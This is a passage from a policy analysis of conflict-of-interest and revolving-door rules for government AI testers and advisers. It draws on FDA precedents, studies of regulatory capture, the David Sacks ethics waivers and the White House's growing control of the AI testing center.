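Section 208 also covers only financial interests. Loyalty to a former employer comes under a separate ethics regulation, 5 C.F.R. 2635.502. For one year, officials should stay out of matters involving a former employer if a reasonable person would question their impartiality, although their agency can authorize them to take part. President Biden issued an order requiring his political appointees to stay out of matters involving former employers for two years, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

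### Jobs after government

Under section 207, former officials can usually take a job with a company they regulated. The restrictions are on what they may say to the government on the company's behalf:

| Who | Restriction | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who worked personally and substantially on a matter involving specific parties | No lobbying any federal agency or court on that matter | Permanent |
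| Anyone who had such a matter under his or her responsibility in the last year of service | The same | 2 years |
| Senior officials | No lobbying their former agency on any matter | 1 year |

Suppose a tester evaluates a company's new model in March and joins the company in June. The tester could never argue with the government about that evaluation on the company's behalf, but could advise colleagues behind the scenes about how the government's tests work. The tester might also be allowed to represent the company on its next model, if lawyers treated that review as a separate matter. The one-year restriction would apply only if the tester had senior pay, which in 2025 meant a base salary of about $195,000 or more.

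The statute also lets former officials give the government purely scientific or technological information under procedures the agency accepts. This exception is sensible for a technical field, but much of what a developer and its testers discuss is technical. It would be hard to tell an explanation of how a safeguard works from an argument that it is good enough.

### Stricter rules for drug and device reviewers

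Under an additional FDA rule, 5 C.F.R. 5501.104, employees who must file financial disclosures, and their spouses and minor children, generally cannot own shares in a "significantly regulated organization," a company that gets at least 10% of its sales from products the FDA regulates. This ban is simpler to enforce than recusal because nobody has to work out which of the agency's decisions might affect a given company.

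The FDA treats its outside advisers more leniently. They can serve despite a financial interest if they get a waiver, but the agency must publish the nature and size of the interest and the reasons for the waiver, usually at least 15 days before the meeting. Critics can then object while there is still time to replace the adviser.

Private organizations can review some lower-risk medical devices. Section 523 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act bars a device maker from owning, controlling, or having financial ties to the reviewing organization, which must publish a yearly statement on how it has followed the conflict-of-interest rules. Yet the device maker chooses the reviewer and pays its fee. The main protection against leniency is that the reviewer only makes a recommendation, which the FDA has 30 days to accept or reject.

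The Commerce Department's export licensing officers and AI testers follow the general federal rules, and the department does not appear to have added a ban on owning shares, as the FDA has. Ordinary licensing partly makes up for this because several departments review each application, so an official with a conflict would have to persuade the others. The June letter to Anthropic bypassed that review.

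### Advisers' ties and votes

The best evidence on advisers comes from Pham-Kanter (2014), *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*. The study covered 15,739 votes by 1,379 members of the FDA's drug committees between 1997 and 2011. Members with a financial tie only to the company whose drug was under discussion had 1.49 times the odds of voting for the drug as members with no ties. The odds were 4.97 times as high for members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no significant bias.

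If a member without ties would support a drug 60% of the time, these odds ratios would put the figure at about 69% for a member tied only to the company and about 88% for one who sat only on its advisory board. These differences are large, but the study could not prove that the money caused them, since a company may hire experts who already think well of its drug.

Reviewers' conflicts of interest may have little effect on final decisions. Lurie and colleagues (2006) examined FDA drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004 and found that removing every member with a conflict would not have changed the majority's position at any of them. The FDA also doesn't have to follow its committees' advice. Conflicts probably matter more where one or two people decide, as in the June talks over Fable 5, because there is no majority to outvote a biased official.

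### Reviewers' later careers

Bien and Prasad (2016), in *Future Jobs of FDA's Haematology-Oncology Reviewers*, traced 55 people who reviewed cancer and blood drugs for the FDA between 2001 and 2010. Of the 26 who left the agency, 15 went on to work or consult for the drug industry. This shows that the move is common, but the study did not examine whether those 15 had been easier on drug companies while at the FDA. The sample is also small and covers a single specialty.

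Research on other agencies has compared officials' decisions with their later jobs, and the results conflict. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and that those patents tended to be of lower quality. DeHaan and colleagues (2015) followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission and found that those with better prospects in private practice mostly enforced the law more aggressively, perhaps to show their skill.

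The kind of job an official hopes for may explain the difference. A law firm that defends companies wants lawyers who know how to win, while a company with patent applications benefits directly from a generous examiner. AI testers seem to resemble patent examiners in one way, since the developers they test are also their most likely future employers. But a lab may also hire testers because they are good at finding dangerous flaws, in which case a tough evaluation would improve their chances of being hired. The evidence does not establish which incentive would be stronger.

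### Who pays the reviewer

The user fees that pay for the FDA to meet its review deadlines also make the agency depend on drug companies. *From FDA to MHRA* (Demasi, 2022) reported that industry supplied about 65% of the FDA's funding for drug regulation, 86% of the British regulator's and 96% of the Australian regulator's. These figures show that the regulators depend on industry money, but not whether that makes them more lenient.

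*The Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) argues that the FDA's user fees affect policy more than they affect individual reviews. It concludes that the renewals every five years have also loosened approval standards and given industry more say in the FDA's work. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster access to drugs under the fee system had saved more than twice as many life-years as could have been lost to withdrawn drugs, even on extreme assumptions. Both could be right, but neither study separates the effect of who pays from the effects of the deadlines and extra staff.

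Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors routinely reported levels just under the legal limit when the true levels were higher. In an experiment described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors*, Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some plants, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and their plants cut their pollution. Rechecking and, later, bonuses for accuracy also contributed, so the improvement was not due only to the change in how auditors were paid.

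The result suggests a risk in the FRONTIER Act, which relies on private auditors for AI developers. The bill would license the auditors, but they would still have a reason to please the company that hires them. A central office could instead assign the auditors and collect their fees from developers.

The government's own AI testers charge no fees, but they could depend on companies for other resources. In June Anthropic promised them staff and computing power. Suppose a developer lent the testing center ten engineers, each costing $500,000 a year, including the computing they used. That help would be worth $5 million, half the center's budget, and would give the center a strong reason not to upset the developer. Section 209 generally bars outside employers from paying federal officials for their government work, but engineers who help the testers without joining the government would stay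 on their company's payroll.

### The shortage of independent experts

The main objection to strict rules is that the people who know most about a product have often worked for the companies that make it. A 2007 study for the FDA by Eastern Research Group found that advisers who needed conflict-of-interest waivers tended to have more expertise than those who did not. Congress capped the number of waivers that year, then removed the cap in 2012 after complaints that the agency was struggling to fill its committees.

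Pham-Kanter found no significant bias among experts with ties to several competing companies, so excluding them would lose their knowledge for little benefit. As a compromise, a ban could apply only to experts tied to only one company, particularly those on its advisory board.

This compromise would help less with AI. A drug expert can consult for five companies at once, but an AI researcher typically works for one lab and may receive much of their pay in its shares, which can be hard to sell before the company goes public. Federal tax law lets officials postpone capital gains tax when they have to sell assets to avoid a conflict. This reduces the cost of leaving a lab, but it doesn't help researchers who can't find a buyer for their shares.

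Recusal is workable if the testers come from different places. Suppose a team of ten has two people from each of five labs, and all ten left their labs within the past year. Eight of them could still test any given lab's model. If six had come from one lab, only four could test that lab's models. These numbers assume that the testers have all sold their shares in their former labs, because a tester who kept them might also have to be recused from testing rivals' models.

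The center's leadership had the same problem in 2026. Collin Burns, who was director for four days that spring, had worked at Anthropic. If he had left the company within the past year, he would normally have needed permission to take part in reviews of its models, in the months when those models caused the government most concern. His successor, Chris Fall, had come from the research organization MITRE and had earlier run the Energy Department's Office of Science, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). Fall would have had fewer conflicts, but also less direct knowledge of how a frontier lab works.

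### The waivers for David Sacks

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, has the best-documented conflict-of-interest waivers of any AI official. On March 5, 2025, the White House counsel, David Warrington, waived any conflict in matters "of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry," according to The Lever's *Trump issues ethics waiver for his AI crypto czar*. That wording covers rules for the whole cryptocurrency industry but not a decision about one named company.

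Sacks later faced criticism over his AI investments too. *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments*, a December 2025 NPR report published by The Public's Radio, says that he sold his interests in Amazon, Meta and xAI, but that he and his firm, Craft Ventures, kept more than 400 investments in AI-related technology companies. Kathleen Clark of Washington University in St. Louis, who specializes in government ethics, called his documents "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a presidential pardon in advance.

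Sacks replied that he had given up investments worth hundreds of millions of dollars at substantial cost to himself, and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found no conflicts. His sales weaken the charge that he took the job to make money. The approval is harder to judge. The Lever noted that Trump had fired the office's Senate-confirmed director a month before the March waiver. According to a letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee, Sacks's financial disclosure form was not public, so outsiders could not check the facts in the waiver.

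Sacks's status as a special government employee was also in dispute. This category is for people who work for the government for no more than 130 days a year. In a September 2025 letter, Senator Warren's office (2025) pointed out that such employees face looser ethics rules because their service is short. For example, they can accept private pay for time they spend on government work.

Most officials deal with conflicts by recusing themselves. In a May 2025 ethics agreement (Office of Government Ethics, 2025), the nominee for US chief technology officer promised to stay out of matters in which he had a financial interest, as section 208 requires. Recusal suits an official with a few holdings, but it would keep an AI adviser with hundreds of AI investments from doing much of the job, so the realistic choices were to sell the investments, get a waiver or appoint someone else.

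*AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by the campaign group Revolving Door Project, reports that by July 2026 Sacks had left that post but was co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. It lists Replit, an AI coding company, and Anduril, a defense contractor, among Craft's investments. Trump has commissioned a report on AI risks from the council, according to a White House statement quoted by ABC News. The council's advice could affect the value of many AI companies, but section 208 may not apply, because a report this broad might not count as a particular matter. The council could still publish its members' AI holdings with the report, much as the FDA does before a committee meets.

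### Conflicts that belong to the government

Section 208 covers officials' private interests but not conflicts between an agency's own jobs. The NSA decides which models are covered, and it also wants access to every model for its own work. If a developer refused to supply a model for spying, the agency could use a review to pressure the company, even if no official stood to gain financially. The Pentagon helped build the testing framework, but it also buys AI and is Anthropic's opponent in court.

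Buying from a company can also make the government more lenient. An agency that has built its systems around one model would suffer if that model were suspended, so it has a reason to play down a flaw in it. The Commerce Department also has two roles, promoting exports of American AI and deciding when to restrict them.

Congress has sometimes separated such roles. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors until a 1974 law abolished it and gave licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Full separation would be harder for AI testing, because the NSA's hacking experts are the reason for involving it. But the NSA could run the tests while an agency that does not use the models for intelligence work decides which models are covered.

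### Complaints from competitors

Conflict-of-interest rules for officials do not apply to the companies that give them information. Amazon, whose report led to the hold on Fable 5, had invested in Anthropic but also builds its own models, so it could have gained or lost from the shutdown. Officials should not ignore a warning just because it comes from a competitor, which may have the skill and motive to find a real flaw, but they do need to know what the competitor stands to gain.

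Drug law has a procedure for handling safety objections from competitors. Companies that sell brand-name drugs have often petitioned the FDA to delay cheaper generic versions, citing safety concerns. Under section 505(q) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, petitioners must certify that they have included the unfavorable information they know of, state when they learned of the problem and disclose who is paying them. The FDA may delay a generic drug because of a petition only if the delay is necessary to protect public health. Carrier and Minniti (2016) found that the agency denied 92% of these petitions between 2011 and 2015, which suggests that many had little merit.

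A similar rule for AI would have required Amazon to disclose its investment and its competing models. If its researchers had known that weaker models could find the same software flaws, they would have had to disclose that too. In an emergency, officials could still have acted within hours and collected the certification afterward.

### The testing center and the White House

The testing center's ties to the White House have grown since the spring of 2026. In April, Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to help manage it, Reuters reported, citing The Information. In October, the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

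In a November 8 article carried by ABC News, the Associated Press described a looser arrangement, in which two unnamed former government officials said the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center still had no permanent head. When Fall resigned in July, Commerce officials said they had always regarded his appointment as temporary and expected to name a successor within weeks, according to Bennet.

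The center had also stopped publishing its research. On June 10, two days before Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed news that the center had been ordered to stop. The timing makes it unlikely that officials gave the order to hide a dispute over Fable 5. But because of the order, the center was not publishing reports on leading models when its opinion of Fable's safeguards became important.

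A White House official told The Information that the center's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI because of coordination problems with Commerce. That is plausible, since Anthropic had to deal with Commerce, the NSA, the Treasury and two White House offices in June, and a single chain of command might have given it a clearer answer. The White House did not respond to the AP's specific questions about the center. Its statement mentioned the Super Intelligence Force and the report on risks, and promised continued American leadership.

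Critics told the AP that the center's findings could be altered or muted in deference to the technology industry. Officials could also press for a harsh finding about a company they disliked. Either problem is more likely if testers report to Cairncross's office. That office has also handled the lists of customers cleared for early access, so testers would be judging models for the same people who decide who may use them.

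Others argue that being closer to Trump could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The center could use both, since it has $10 million a year and no power to make anyone act on its findings. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the center more funding and support. A developer may have good reasons to want competent testers, but Congress would better protect the center's independence by funding it directly than by leaving it to rely on the goodwill of the White House or the labs.

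The center could advise the White House closely and still control its own findings. The AP compared it with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars and publishes the results. The center could publish an unclassified summary of each test within, say, 30 days of a model's launch, unless a named official gave a written security reason for withholding it. Its staff would then have some protection against pressure to change a result, and Congress would know whom to question about a missing report.
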